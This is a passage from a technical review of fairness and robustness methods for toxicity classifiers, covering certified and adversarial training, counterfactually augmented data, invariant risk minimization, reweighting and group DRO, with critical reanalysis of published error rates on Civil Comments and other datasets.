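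On toxicity, adding the pairs to robustness training gave a higher (worse) equalized odds score than robustness training alone. Pruksachatkun and colleagues suggest this is because the pairs include no words for sexual orientation or non-binary gender, and so may help only with comments about men and women. That could explain a lack of improvement, but it doesn't explain the increase.

Another explanation, at least for IBP, may be that the network with gender pairs was a better classifier that flagged more comments, some of them wrongly. In the table, its TPED barely changed when the pairs were added, and the entire increase came from its FPED, which went from 0.005 to 0.062. Its AUC rose at the same time, from 0.913 to 0.947. With SAFER the AUC also rose, from 0.918 to 0.968, but both FPED and TPED increased. It is odd that an extra restriction improved classification so much, and chance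 differences between training runs may account for some of the improvement.

### A small gap or a small number of flags?

Pruksachatkun and colleagues acknowledge that a useless classifier can look perfectly fair by these measures, for instance by flagging nothing. Their IBP network may have become somewhat like such a classifier.

An FPED of 0.005 is suspiciously low for a test set of this size. Civil Comments has about 1,000 harmless comments about heterosexual people, so a test set of 97,320 should have about 54. If a perfectly fair classifier wrongly flagged 5% of harmless comments in every group, chance alone would move the measured rate for those 54 by about 0.024 on average, nearly five times the FPED that IBP achieved over all the groups together. Unless the researchers merged the small groups or left them out, the network's FPR was probably close to zero.

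A classifier that flags nothing would have a certified accuracy of about 92%, because 92% of the collection is harmless and no substitution can change a constant answer. IBP's 93.4% is only slightly higher. If the test set has the same share of toxic comments, the network must have flagged at least 18% of them to reach that figure, but it could have missed the other 82%.

The same calculation gives SAFER a TPR of at least 59%, and its FPED of 0.144 means that it flagged some harmless comments, so its improvement is harder to dismiss. However, its certified accuracy of 96.7% is surprisingly high. Certified accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, and *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* reports an ordinary accuracy of 94.65% for a smaller relative of BERT on the same collection. If Pruksachatkun and colleagues certified only a sample with a smaller share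 of toxic comments, the lower limits on the TPRs don't hold.

The paper's appendix doesn't settle the matter. It lists learning rates and similar settings but gives no TPR or FPR for any group. It does say how the researchers chose those settings, which was by minimising

FPED + TPED + (1 − certified accuracy) + (1 − task performance)

on validation data. On the test results above, the ordinary convolutional network totals 1.28 and IBP totals 0.34. A classifier that gives every comment the same low score would total about 0.58, so by this rule it would beat the ordinary network easily.

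Pruksachatkun and colleagues also used LIME, a program that estimates which words most influenced a prediction, on 488 harmless comments that the ordinary network had flagged and the IBP network had not. Gender words appeared among the five most influential words 37 times for the ordinary network and 23 times for the IBP network. This supports the idea that IBP made the network rely less on such words, but the choice of comments favours that result, because only the ordinary network misclassified them. They report no corresponding count of toxic comments that only the IBP network missed.

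To compare the two networks fairly, one could raise the ordinary network's threshold until it flagged only as many comments as the IBP network, then compare the TPRs and FPRs for each group. If the gaps between groups were as small as the IBP network's, certified training would have added nothing to fairness, and the ordinary network would still have the better AUC.

### Robust training can widen gaps between classes

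Research on images gives a reason to expect that robust training might make a toxicity classifier flag less. In adversarial training, a program alters each training example slightly to raise the classifier's loss, and the classifier then learns from the altered version. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with equally many examples of ten classes. These are its error rates on unaltered photographs:

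| Training | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |

The classes that were already hardest lost the most accuracy and gained the least protection. Under attack, the ordinary network misclassified every photograph, while the adversarially trained one misclassified 82.7% of the cats and 34.3% of the cars. Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with randomized smoothing, the image method that SAFER is based on.

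Robust training can widen the gap in error rates between two classes when one is more spread out than the other, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the easy class averages −2 with a standard deviation of 1, the hard class averages 2 with a standard deviation of 2, and the two are equally common. The single cutoff with the fewest errors is −0.34, which misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard one. Now let an attacker move any example by up to 1 towards the other class. The averages move to −1 and 1, and the best cutoff against the attack is 0.24. Without an attack, this cutoff misclassifies only 1.3% of the easy class but 18.9% of the hard one.

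If toxic comments vary more than harmless ones, the same process would make a robust classifier miss more toxic comments and flag fewer harmless ones. The rarity of toxic comments would add to the effect, because a network that loses some of its ability to fit the data can keep most of its accuracy by labeling nearly everything harmless. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on the toxicity models.

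Researchers have since proposed many ways to make performance more even across classes, and *GF-Score* (2026) lists several. Xu and colleagues' method gives the worse-off classes more weight and stronger attacks during training. Its best version cut the worst class's error under attack from 82.7% to 69.5%, but average error without an attack rose from 15.5% to 17.0%. The review *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) adds that, conversely, fairness methods can make the groups they are meant to help more vulnerable to attack.

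A gap between classes such as "cat" and "car", or "toxic" and "harmless", is a gap between labels, whereas group fairness compares men with women within a label. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) measured the group gap directly, using census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. Ordinary logistic regression predicted a high income for men 18.95 percentage points more often than for women, and adversarial training left this gap almost unchanged at 18.48 points. But the gap grew less under attack with adversarial training, by 0.70 points compared with 4.91 with ordinary training.

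Rivas and Frank then added a limit on that gap during training. A moderate limit halved it, to 9.13 points, but also changed which sex had the higher TPR. The adversarially trained model's TPR was 17.3 points higher for men without the limit and 3.0 points higher for women with it. The small lead for women is uncertain because the TPR gaps varied by more than four points between the three runs, but a small neural network's TPR also went from 8.7 points higher for men to 8.7 points higher for women.

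Robust training may make a toxicity classifier rely more or less on identity terms. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies a simplified version of this problem with two features. One always matches the correct label, while the other, spurious feature usually matches it in the training data but not in the test data. Suppose the reliable feature averages 1 or −1 depending on the label, and the spurious one averages 3 or −3, usually with the same sign. An attack that moves both by 0.5 halves the reliable signal but weakens the spurious one by only a sixth, which makes the spurious feature relatively more useful to a classifier trained under attack. In the paper's analysis, this harms test performance when the spurious feature is easier to read than the reliable one and the correlation is strong. When the correlation is moderate,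 or the reliable feature is easier to read, training with attacks that move every feature by the same amount can improve test performance.

Both outcomes seem possible for toxicity. An identity term is a single word and easier to detect than sarcasm or contempt, which can depend on a whole sentence. But the link between identity terms and toxicity in Civil Comments is far from perfect, because most comments about every group are harmless. The theory concerns linear classifiers and was tested only on synthetic data. Real toxicity classifiers also differ in how exposed each group is, and *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) finds that the best defence depends on the dataset.

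The effect of training on identity terms also depends on which words have permitted replacements. Nearly half of the 50,000 words in Jia and colleagues' vocabulary have none. IBP's box around such a word is a single point, so the worst-case loss does not directly reduce the network's reliance on it. Training therefore makes an insult with many synonyms a less dependable signal but leaves an identity term with no replacements as dependable as before. "Girl" has replacements in the list that Pruksachatkun and colleagues used, but they don't say whether "gay" or "lesbian" does. If those words have none, IBP could have made the network rely on them more, and the fall in FPED would need another explanation, such as a network that seldom flags anything.

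## Training on minimally edited examples with the opposite label

Logit pairing and certified training train a classifier to ignore certain changes to a text, whereas counterfactually augmented data (CAD) trains it to respond to the changes that matter. An editor alters a training text just enough to flip its correct label, and the classifier trains on both versions. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowdworkers to edit film reviews this way. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in a remark about a scene in a sports movie and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

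To see why this should help, suppose the word "romantic" appears in 30 positive reviews and 10 negative ones, so a classifier learns to treat it as praise. Editors reverse the sentiment of all 40 reviews but keep the word, because it isn't what makes a review positive. That adds 10 positive and 30 negative reviews containing "romantic", bringing the totals to 40 each, so the word no longer predicts the label. "Worst" stays informative because the editors replace it when they turn a negative review into a positive one. Nobody has to list the misleading words in advance, an advantage over methods that need a list of identity terms.

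Kaushik and colleagues saw this happen with a simple word-weighting classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews. It relied on the words "romantic" and "horror", which lost their influence once the edited reviews were added to the training data. Trained on the original reviews alone, it classified about 80% of unedited reviews correctly but only 51% of edited ones, no better than guessing. BERT's accuracy dropped less, from 87% on unedited reviews to 82% on edited ones.

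The most even comparison is between training sets of the same size. BERT trained on about 3,400 film reviews, half of them edited, was 88.5% accurate on unedited film reviews, compared with 90.2% when all the training reviews were originals. But including edited reviews raised its accuracy on other kinds of text, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews and from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets.

### How CAD differs from an identity swap

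An identity swap changes the group and keeps the label, while counterfactually augmented data (CAD) changes whatever makes the text harmful and flips the label. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "Females should not commentate on sport", which an editor made non-sexist by changing "Females" to "AI". An identity swap would have changed "Females" to "Males" and kept the label "sexist".

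A classifier can fit both examples by treating all gender words alike, to pass the swap test, while still treating sentences with a gender word differently from sentences without one. It could then flag every mention of women or men and pass every swap test between them.

CAD can even strengthen the link between an identity term and the harmful label. Suppose "Muslim" appears in 60 hateful posts and 20 harmless ones, and editors add an opposite-label version of each. If they change only other words, the term ends up in 80 hateful and 80 harmless posts. But if they make the hateful posts harmless by replacing "Muslims" with "my brother", and the harmless posts hateful by adding an insult, the term ends up in 80 hateful posts and 20 harmless ones. The hateful share of posts containing it then rises from 75% to 80%.

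Sen and colleagues distinguish these two ways of editing. Construct-driven edits change the words most closely tied to what the classifier should detect (the "construct"), which they take to be gender words for sexism and identity terms for hate speech. Construct-agnostic edits are more general, such as adding a negation or, in hate speech, changing a word that expresses emotion. They sorted the edits automatically with word lists, which gave the right type for 89 of the 100 pairs they checked. Of the sexism edits, 79% changed a gender word. Only 23% of the hate speech edits changed an identity term, while 55% changed an emotional word.

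The sexism edits also go in only one direction. Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Call me sexist, but*, collected them by asking crowdworkers to make sexist tweets and questionnaire statements non-sexist. The edited texts therefore include many harmless examples with the gender word removed, but few that mention women without being sexist.

### Worse on familiar data, better on new data

In the 2021 experiments, Sen and colleagues trained BERT and logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each word a fixed weight, to detect sentiment, sexism and hate speech. They replaced half of the original texts in each training set with edited ones, or a quarter for sexism, keeping its size constant. The scores below are for BERT. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, which are positive and negative for sentiment, and harmful and harmless for the other two tasks.

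| Task | In-domain, originals only | In-domain, with CAD | Out-of-domain, originals only | Out-of-domain, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

In all three tasks, CAD lowered performance on texts from the same source as the training data and raised it on texts from other sources. Logistic regression followed the same pattern, with a much larger in-domain loss for hate speech (from 0.92 to 0.72). When Sen and colleagues replaced words in the in-domain texts with synonyms, BERT's macro F1 for hate speech fell from 0.93 to 0.85 with CAD, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 without it. For sentiment and sexism, the drop was slightly smaller with CAD (0.04) than without it (0.06).

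The logistic regression's weights suggest why. In the sexism classifier, the weight of "football" fell from 2.98 to 1.25. The word probably predicted sexism only because the training data contained many sexist remarks about sport, so a lower weight should help the classifier on other data. Meanwhile, the weight of "women" rose from 3.67 to 6.08 and that of "woman" from 2.39 to 4.31.

Sen and colleagues counted the second change as an improvement too, because they treated gender words as core features of sexism. Dixon and colleagues would have called a heavier weight on "women" unintended bias. Both views have some merit, since sexism is about gender and most sentences about women aren't sexist. A classifier that weights individual words can't represent both facts well, but BERT can in principle, because its representation of a word depends on the context.

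### False positives on texts with identity terms

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested whether CAD makes classifiers flag harmless texts that mention groups. They used the sexism and hate speech tasks, the same two kinds of classifier, and two main test sets. The first consists of out-of-domain tweets. For hate speech, it has 625 hateful and 865 harmless tweets that contain an identity term, and for sexism, it has 1,178 sexist and 1,046 harmless tweets that contain a gender word. The second is HateCheck, the suite of hand-checked test sentences. For the sexism task, they used only its sentences about women. They also report results for in-domain texts with identity terms.

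Each cell gives BERT's result without CAD, then with it. The last column, which is not in their paper, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. This difference is 0 for a classifier that flags texts at random and 1 for a perfect one.

| Test texts | Macro F1 | FPR | TPR | TPR − FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, out-of-domain tweets | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.36 → 0.43 | 0.56 → 0.76 | 0.20 → 0.33 |
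| Sexism, out-of-domain tweets | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.16 → 0.37 | 0.36 → 0.67 | 0.20 → 0.30 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.65 → 0.87 | 0.41 → 0.79 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 0.49 → 0.53 | 0.32 → 0.49 | 0.43 → 0.59 | 0.11 → 0.10 |
| Hate speech, in-domain | 0.99 → 0.92 | 0.00 → 0.10 | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.98 → 0.84 |
| Sexism, in-domain | 0.81 → 0.76 | 0.21 → 0.41 | 0.83 → 0.91 | 0.62 → 0.50 |

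The FPR rose in five of the six tests. For sexism on out-of-domain tweets, it more than doubled, and the classifier wrongly flagged over a third of the harmless tweets. The in-domain hate speech test had only 40 harmless texts, so the rise there was about four more mistakes. With logistic regression, the FPR rose in all six tests.

Hate speech on HateCheck is the exception. The FPR fell by two thirds, and the classifier also caught more hate. Sen and colleagues looked at the sentences that only the classifier trained with CAD got right and found many that are kind to minorities, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". They suggest that the classifier learned to recognize such sentences from the many edits that changed emotional words. Similarity between the edits and the test sentences may also have helped, since Bertie Vidgen led the collection of the hate speech training data and co-wrote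 HateCheck.

### Is it only a lower threshold?

Sen and colleagues conclude that CAD can increase unintended bias. But the classifiers trained with CAD also caught more of the harmful texts, except on the in-domain hate speech texts. Lowering the threshold of an ordinary classifier would also make it flag more texts, both harmful and harmless. In the sexism task, the training data may have encouraged more flagging, because half of the texts in the CAD mixture were sexist, compared with 44% of the originals.

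On the out-of-domain tweets, TPR − FPR rose from 0.20 to 0.33 for hate speech and from 0.20 to 0.30 for sexism. At the reported threshold, the classifiers became better at telling harmful tweets with identity terms from harmless ones, rather than just flagging more of both. However, TPR − FPR also depends on the threshold. A fairer test would be to lower the ordinary classifier's threshold until it caught as many harmful texts as the one trained with CAD, and then compare their FPRs. Sen and colleagues report rates at only one threshold and no AUC, so their results don't allow this comparison.

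A rough estimate is possible if the scores of harmful and harmless texts follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves is then

d = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the ordinary hate speech classifier, d is 0.15 + 0.36 = 0.51. To catch 76% of the hateful tweets, it would have to flag about 58% of the harmless ones, whereas the classifier trained with CAD flagged 43%. The same calculation for sexism gives 42% for the ordinary classifier and 37% with CAD. On these tweets, CAD may therefore have reduced false positives for a given amount of abuse caught.

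The estimate is less favourable elsewhere. On HateCheck's sentences about women, the matched rates are 47% for the ordinary classifier and 49% with CAD, so a lower threshold could explain the whole increase. On in-domain sexism, the rates are 34% and 41%, a difference that a lower threshold can't explain.

### Texts without identity terms

A lower threshold should raise the FPR for texts with and without identity terms. The 2022 paper gives no rates for texts without them, but the tweets in its test are a subset of the out-of-domain tweets from 2021. Both papers list the same BERT settings and training times, so they probably describe the same classifiers. The 2021 scores imply how many errors of each kind BERT made on all the tweets. Subtracting the errors on tweets with identity terms leaves an estimate for the rest.

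| Harmless tweets flagged | Originals only | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, with identity terms | 36% | 43% |
| Hate speech, without (estimate) | 31% | 22% |
| Sexism, with gender words | 16% | 37% |
| Sexism, without (estimate) | 6% | 9% |

The published scores have only two decimals, so the estimates could be off by up to ten points. Even in the least favourable case, the gap between the two kinds of tweet widens in both tasks. For hate speech, the FPR on tweets without identity terms seems to have fallen, as does the share of hateful tweets detected among them, from about 63% to 54%. A single change of threshold would not explain these results. CAD probably raised the scores of tweets with identity terms relative to other tweets, as Sen and colleagues feared.

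This fits with the better separation among tweets that contain identity terms. If CAD raises the scores of all tweets about groups and raises the hateful ones most, the Subgroup AUC improves. But the BPSN AUC can get worse, because harmless tweets about groups move up past hateful tweets that don't mention a group. A site that applies one threshold to all posts would then remove a larger share of harmless posts about groups than of other harmless posts. Raising the threshold would remove fewer of both, but the site would miss more hateful posts without identity terms.

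None of these figures is broken down by group. Sen and colleagues pooled all identity terms, so the FPR might have risen equally for Muslims, women and gay people, or mostly for one of them. The out-of-domain tweets also combine sexism against men with sexism against women. HateCheck would have allowed a comparison between groups for hate speech.

### Mixing the types of edit

Sen and colleagues also trained classifiers with only construct-driven edits, only construct-agnostic edits, or equal parts of both. The edits made up 20% of the training data each time. On HateCheck, BERT had the highest false positive rate with construct-driven edits in both tasks. For hate speech, these edits didn't bring a higher F1, and the mixture gave fewer false positives without a loss in F1. Sen and colleagues recommend using varied edits. On the out-of-domain tweets, no type of edit was clearly best.

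The FPR on in-domain sexism differed little, at 29% with construct-driven edits, 27% with construct-agnostic edits and 25% with the mixture. Each figure has a margin of error of more than four points, because there were only 385 harmless texts. All three are well below the 41% in the main experiment, where edited texts made up 25% of the data and sexist texts exactly half. The amount of CAD and the balance of labels may matter at least as much as the type of edit.

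A more general reason to vary the edits is that whatever the editors leave unchanged appears under both labels and so looks irrelevant, even if it matters, as Joshi and He (2021) point out in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. In the example about sport, the sexist and non-sexist sentences both contain "should not" and differ only in their first word. A classifier trained on many such pairs learns to rely on gender words and ignore the demand that someone be excluded.

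They prove a version of this for a linear classifier. Suppose the genuine signals and the misleading ones are equally strong overall, and editors change only some of the genuine signals. If those account for less than

(1 + √13) / 6 ≈ 0.77

of the genuine signals' squared strength, the classifier does worse on new data than it would have done without CAD. Real language doesn't come with such a number, but the result shows that edits can be correct and still do harm by being too narrow.

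Joshi and He trained RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After training on edits that only inserted words, the model was 79% accurate on other insertions but 55% accurate on edits that added or removed a negation. Training on ordinary examples gave 69% accuracy on those negation edits. When they included more types of edit but kept the amount of data fixed, accuracy rose on a different collection of sentences.

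### Edits written by language models

Human editing is slow and expensive. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 for each revision, and revising a film review took about five minutes. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues tested whether language models could edit sexism and hate speech data instead, in *People Make Better Edits* (2023). They used ChatGPT, Flan-T5 (an open model from Google) and Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 trained to produce edits. They trained RoBERTa on each kind of edit and tested it on several out-of-domain datasets.

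Human edits worked best for hate speech, and a mixture of human and automatic edits worked best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits came close to the human ones, while the other two programs did poorly. The main problem was that many automatic edits didn't flip the label. Flan-T5 changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "less willing", which is just as much a stereotype. Two of the researchers checked 100 edits per program and task and found that 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate speech edits had failed. ChatGPT's failure rates were 14% and 42%. If edited texts make up half of the hate speech data, a 42% failure rate means about a fifth of the training labels are wrong, so it is surprising that ChatGPT's edits helped as much as they did.

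Sen and colleagues also examined which edits were easy for RoBERTa to learn from. Edits that made a post hateful by adding an identity term were among the easier ones, and the researchers warn that training on them could strengthen the association between identity terms and hate. They measured only F1, not false positives.

More recent work has focused on the quality of the edits. *SALAD* (2025) has an LLM edit texts to flip their labels, for instance from sexist to non-sexist, and trains on the results as contrasting examples. *Macro* (2026) reports that edits from its own method improved accuracy on two multilingual datasets, while edits from a simpler method lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), training on edits in several languages generally made classifiers more robust on one of the tasks, but training only on English edits usually made them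 less robust.

Human edits have faults too. Wang and Song tested four current LLMs, without further training, on the film reviews from Kaushik and colleagues. The models classified 94% to 98% of most kinds of review correctly, but only 78% to 90% of those that people had edited from negative to positive. All four models misclassified 170 of the same texts, and 83 of these were negative reviews edited to be positive. The models' explanations often pointed to leftover complaints or sarcasm, so some of the edits may not have fully flipped the label.

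No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the 2022 false-positive test with a current model. A useful replication would report the BPSN AUC for each group and compare CAD with ordinary training at thresholds where both catch the same share of abuse.

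## Training for changes in data source and group proportions

Identity swaps and counterfactually augmented data change the texts themselves. Another family of methods keeps the texts as they are and changes how much each one counts in training. These methods require a label for each training comment's source or the group it mentions, but they don't require pairs of sentences. They are designed for the two kinds of change that Koh and colleagues describe: a new data source and new proportions of groups.

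### Keeping only what holds in every source

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) begins with a classifier trained to tell cows from camels. Most cows in its training photographs stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts, so it learns to rely on the landscape and fails on a cow at the beach. The share of cows photographed in pastures varies, perhaps from 80% in one country to 90% in another, whereas the shape of a cow is the same in both. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) tries to use this difference by keeping the training data separated by source and looking for features that predict the label in the same way in every source.

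In the practical version, training minimises

Σ [ R_e(g) + λ · (slope of R_e(w · g) at w = 1)² ], summed over the sources e

Here g is the classifier's logit and R_e is its average loss on source e. The second term measures how the loss on each source would change if every logit were multiplied by a number w slightly above or below 1. If this would lower the loss, the classifier is underconfident or overconfident on that source, and the penalty grows.

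For example, suppose a classifier uses only whether a comment mentions a certain group. In one source this matches the toxicity label for 80% of comments, and in another for 90%. The best single rule gives comments that mention the group a score of 0.85 and the others 0.15, which is too extreme for the first source and not extreme enough for the second. The slopes are 0.087 and −0.087, so their squares add up to 0.015. The ordinary losses add up to 0.85, compared with 1.39 for a classifier that scores everything 0.5. Once λ is above about 36, ignoring the mention gives a lower total of loss and penalty. An insult that matched the label for 70% of comments in both sources would add no penalty, so at such values of λ, IRM would produce a classifier that uses the insult rather than the mention.

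A constant score also has a penalty of zero, so if nothing in the text predicts toxicity equally well in every training environment, IRM with a large λ produces a classifier that does no better than guessing.

### A link that reverses

Adragna and colleagues built three equal-sized sets of comments from Civil Comments to test IRM. Half of the comments in each set were toxic, and half were about a chosen identity. In the two training sets, 80% and 90% of the comments about the identity were toxic, but in the test set only 10% were. They encoded each comment with a BERT-type model and trained logistic regression on the encodings, with and without the IRM penalty.

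The table gives percentages averaged over ten runs, first for ordinary training and then for IRM. The equalized odds distance compares test comments about the identity with the other test comments. It is the average of the gap between their false positive rates and the gap between their rates of missed toxic comments.

| Identity | Accuracy, training mix | Accuracy, reversed link | Equalized odds distance |
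|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3 → 80.6 | 48.2 → 58.1 | 49.6 → 29.8 |
| Muslim | 84.7 → 81.1 | 48.6 → 57.0 | 48.8 → 32.5 |
| LGBTQ | 84.4 → 78.7 | 55.7 → 60.5 | 38.2 → 23.6 |
| NeuroDiverse | 83.0 → 80.3 | 63.0 → 62.5 | 26.9 → 25.0 |

For three of the four identities, IRM made the classifier more accurate on the reversed data and fairer. For the fourth, "NeuroDiverse" (mental illness and learning disabilities), accuracy did not improve and fairness barely improved.

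Robustness and fairness are almost the same measurement in this design, so gains in both don't show that one led to the other. A comment is typical here if it fits the training link, meaning that it is toxic and about the identity, or harmless and not about it. Typical comments make up 85% of the training mix and 10% of the test set, so the drop in accuracy from the training mix to the test set is 0.75 times the difference between the classifier's accuracy on typical and on atypical comments. Because every set is balanced, that difference is also the equalized odds distance, as long as both gaps run in the direction of the training link. For "Black" with ordinary training, the distance is 49.6 points, which gives an expected drop of 37.2 points, and the actual drop was 37.1. With IRM, the expected drop is 22.4 points and the actual drop was 22.5. The other identities fit to within about a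 point.

So a classifier that was more accurate on the reversed data had to have more equal error rates, unless it was also more accurate on the training mix. On other test sets, the more accurate classifier might not be the one with more equal error rates. Accuracy changes linearly with the share of typical comments, so it can be calculated for other shares from the table. If "Black" and toxicity were unrelated, ordinary training would be about 68% accurate and IRM about 70%. If more than about 61% of comments were typical, ordinary training would be more accurate, although IRM would still have the smaller gap in error rates. On a real site, the link between "Black" and toxicity is more likely to be weaker than reversed, so IRM would probably improve fairness without improving accuracy much.

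Adragna and colleagues also report demographic parity. The difference in the share of comments flagged fell from 10.3 to 2.4 points for "Black" and rose from 2.3 to 4.3 for "LGBTQ". Neither change is very informative, because a perfect classifier would have a difference of 80 points on this test set, where 10% of the comments about the identity and 90% of the others are toxic.

### What the classifier used instead

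To check whether IRM reduced reliance on the identity, Adragna and colleagues gave both classifiers an extra input indicating whether the comment was about that identity. On the reversed data, ordinary training fell from 48.2% to 38.8% for "Black", while IRM fell only from 58.1% to 56.0%. The extra input may also explain the "NeuroDiverse" result. With it, ordinary training dropped from 63.0% to 47.0% and IRM dropped only to 56.8%, so IRM did better. Without it, the ordinary classifier perhaps couldn't detect the topic well enough to be misled by it.

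The feature IRM used in place of the identity was less reassuring. Adragna and colleagues conclude that it was probably comment length, which is hardly a cause of toxicity and would be of little use on a site that limits post length. They had repeated the experiment with simpler representations, made by either adding up or averaging the vectors of a comment's words. The sum and the average point in the same direction, but only the sum grows with the number of words. With sums, IRM reached 62.3% on the reversed data, but with averages it reached exactly 50% on both that data and the training mix.

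Part of this may be due to the scale of the inputs. Averaged vectors contain much smaller numbers than sums, and the training penalised large weights, so the classifier may have struggled to use them. With averages, ordinary training was 85.1% accurate on the training mix and 12.0% on the reversed data, almost exactly what a classifier would score using the identity input alone. Averaged word vectors should still contain some information about insults, so it is odd that neither method used it.

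Even IRM's best result in the main experiment, 62.5%, is far below the 80.3% that a similar classifier reached on comments mentioning no identity. The results are also somewhat optimistic, since Adragna and colleagues chose the training settings partly by accuracy on the test set, which isn't possible for someone who doesn't yet have comments from the new source. The researchers suggest using Reddit's forums as natural training sources, because opinions about the same group differ so much between them.

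### Giving small groups more weight

Group reweighting needs no separate sources. It sorts the N training comments into G groups, usually one for each combination of identity and label, and gives every comment in a group of size n_g the weight

w = N / (G · n_g)

Suppose 100 comments include 80 harmless and 10 toxic ones that mention no group, and 8 harmless and 2 toxic ones about Muslims. The weights of 0.31, 2.5, 3.1 and 12.5 make each of these four groups count as 25 comments. Half of the weighted comments about Muslims are then toxic, as are half of the others, so mentioning Muslims no longer predicts the label.

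Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) sets the weights by how badly the classifier is doing. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train a network to minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. They keep a weight q_g for every group and alternate between two steps:

- raise the weights of groups with high loss, q_g ← q_g · exp(η · L_g), and rescale them so that they add up to 1
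- adjust the network to reduce Σ q_g · L_g

L_g is the group's current loss, and η controls how quickly the weights change. If two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 0.8 and 0.2, then with η = 0.01 their weights become 65% and 35% after 100 updates.

A small group may be easy and a large one hard, so reweighting and group DRO can behave differently. Sagawa and colleagues compared them on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In the training data, sentence pairs with words like "never" are usually contradictions, and BERT does badly on the exceptions. Its accuracy on the worst group was 66.4% with ordinary training, 64.8% with reweighting and 77.7% with group DRO. Group DRO reduced average accuracy only from 82.8% to 81.4%. Reweighting seems to have focused too much on the rarest group at the expense of the others.

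Group DRO relied on early stopping to do this. Large networks can fit nearly every training example, and when all the losses are close to zero, no group has a clearly higher loss for group DRO to reduce. Without early stopping, group DRO also got only 66.4% on the worst group.

How groups are defined matters as much as the algorithm. Arjovsky and colleagues show that minimising the worst loss over several sources is equivalent, under mild conditions, to training with some fixed weighting of those sources. If mentioning an identity predicts toxicity in every source, no weighting will remove its predictive value. Defining groups by both identity and label avoids this problem, because harmless comments about Muslims, for example, then form their own group.

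### Three training methods on Civil Comments

Mokshit Surana's *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* compares ordinary training, reweighting and group DRO on the same data. Surana took 200,000 Civil Comments, trained DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) on 160,000, and tested it on 20,000. The overall AUC was 0.940 with ordinary training, 0.926 with reweighting and 0.928 with group DRO.

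The BPSN AUC measures how well the classifier ranks toxic comments that mention no group above harmless comments that mention the group. The calibration gap is the expected calibration error on comments that mention the group minus the error on comments that mention no group. Each cell lists the results for ordinary training, reweighting and group DRO, in that order.

| Group | Test comments | BPSN AUC | Calibration gap |
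|---|---|---|---|
| White | 276 | 0.780 / 0.884 / 0.866 | 0.077 / 0.232 / 0.017 |
| Black | 146 | 0.764 / 0.822 / 0.839 | 0.085 / 0.230 / 0.027 |
| Muslim | 247 | 0.823 / 0.910 / 0.894 | 0.061 / 0.092 / −0.014 |
| Christian | 474 | 0.912 / 0.972 / 0.938 | 0.032 / 0.049 / −0.008 |
| Jewish | 83 | 0.850 / 0.928 / 0.883 | 0.134 / 0.160 / 0.011 |
| Female | 566 | 0.880 / 0.940 / 0.892 | 0.029 / 0.069 / 0.007 |
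| Male | 506 | 0.865 / 0.925 / 0.885 | 0.033 / 0.085 / 0.010 |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 | 0.801 / 0.917 / 0.896 | 0.087 / 0.153 / −0.004 |

Both methods raised the BPSN AUC for every group, so harmless comments about these groups ranked lower relative to toxic comments that didn't mention them. But toxic comments about the groups ranked lower too. The BNSP AUC, which compares toxic comments about a group with harmless ones that mention none, fell from 0.948 to 0.830 for "white" with reweighting. A harmless comment outranked abuse of white people in 17% of pairs, up from 5%. The BNSP AUC fell about as much for Christians, women and men, the only other groups with enough toxic comments to measure. Within each group, toxic comments were no easier to tell from harmless ones than before. The methods mostly lowered the scores of all comments about a group relative to other comments.

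*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) finds the same trade-off with simpler classifiers, such as logistic regression and decision trees. Reweighting nearly always lowered the rate of missed positives for the group with fewer positives and raised it for the group with more. When the group with more positives was a minority, its rate rose by 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points. In one case, reweighting turned a decision tree's gap of 0.3 points into one of 4.3 points in the opposite direction. Overall accuracy always changed by less than 0.1 points, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed these shifts. In moderation, the group with more positives is the group that attracts more abuse, so reweighting would reduce its protection.

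### Calibration

Reweighting also tripled the calibration gap for "white", from 0.077 (95% interval 0.064 to 0.144) to 0.232 (0.182 to 0.288), and the intervals don't overlap. The gap for "Jewish" increased too, but its two intervals overlap almost entirely, so that increase could be due to chance.

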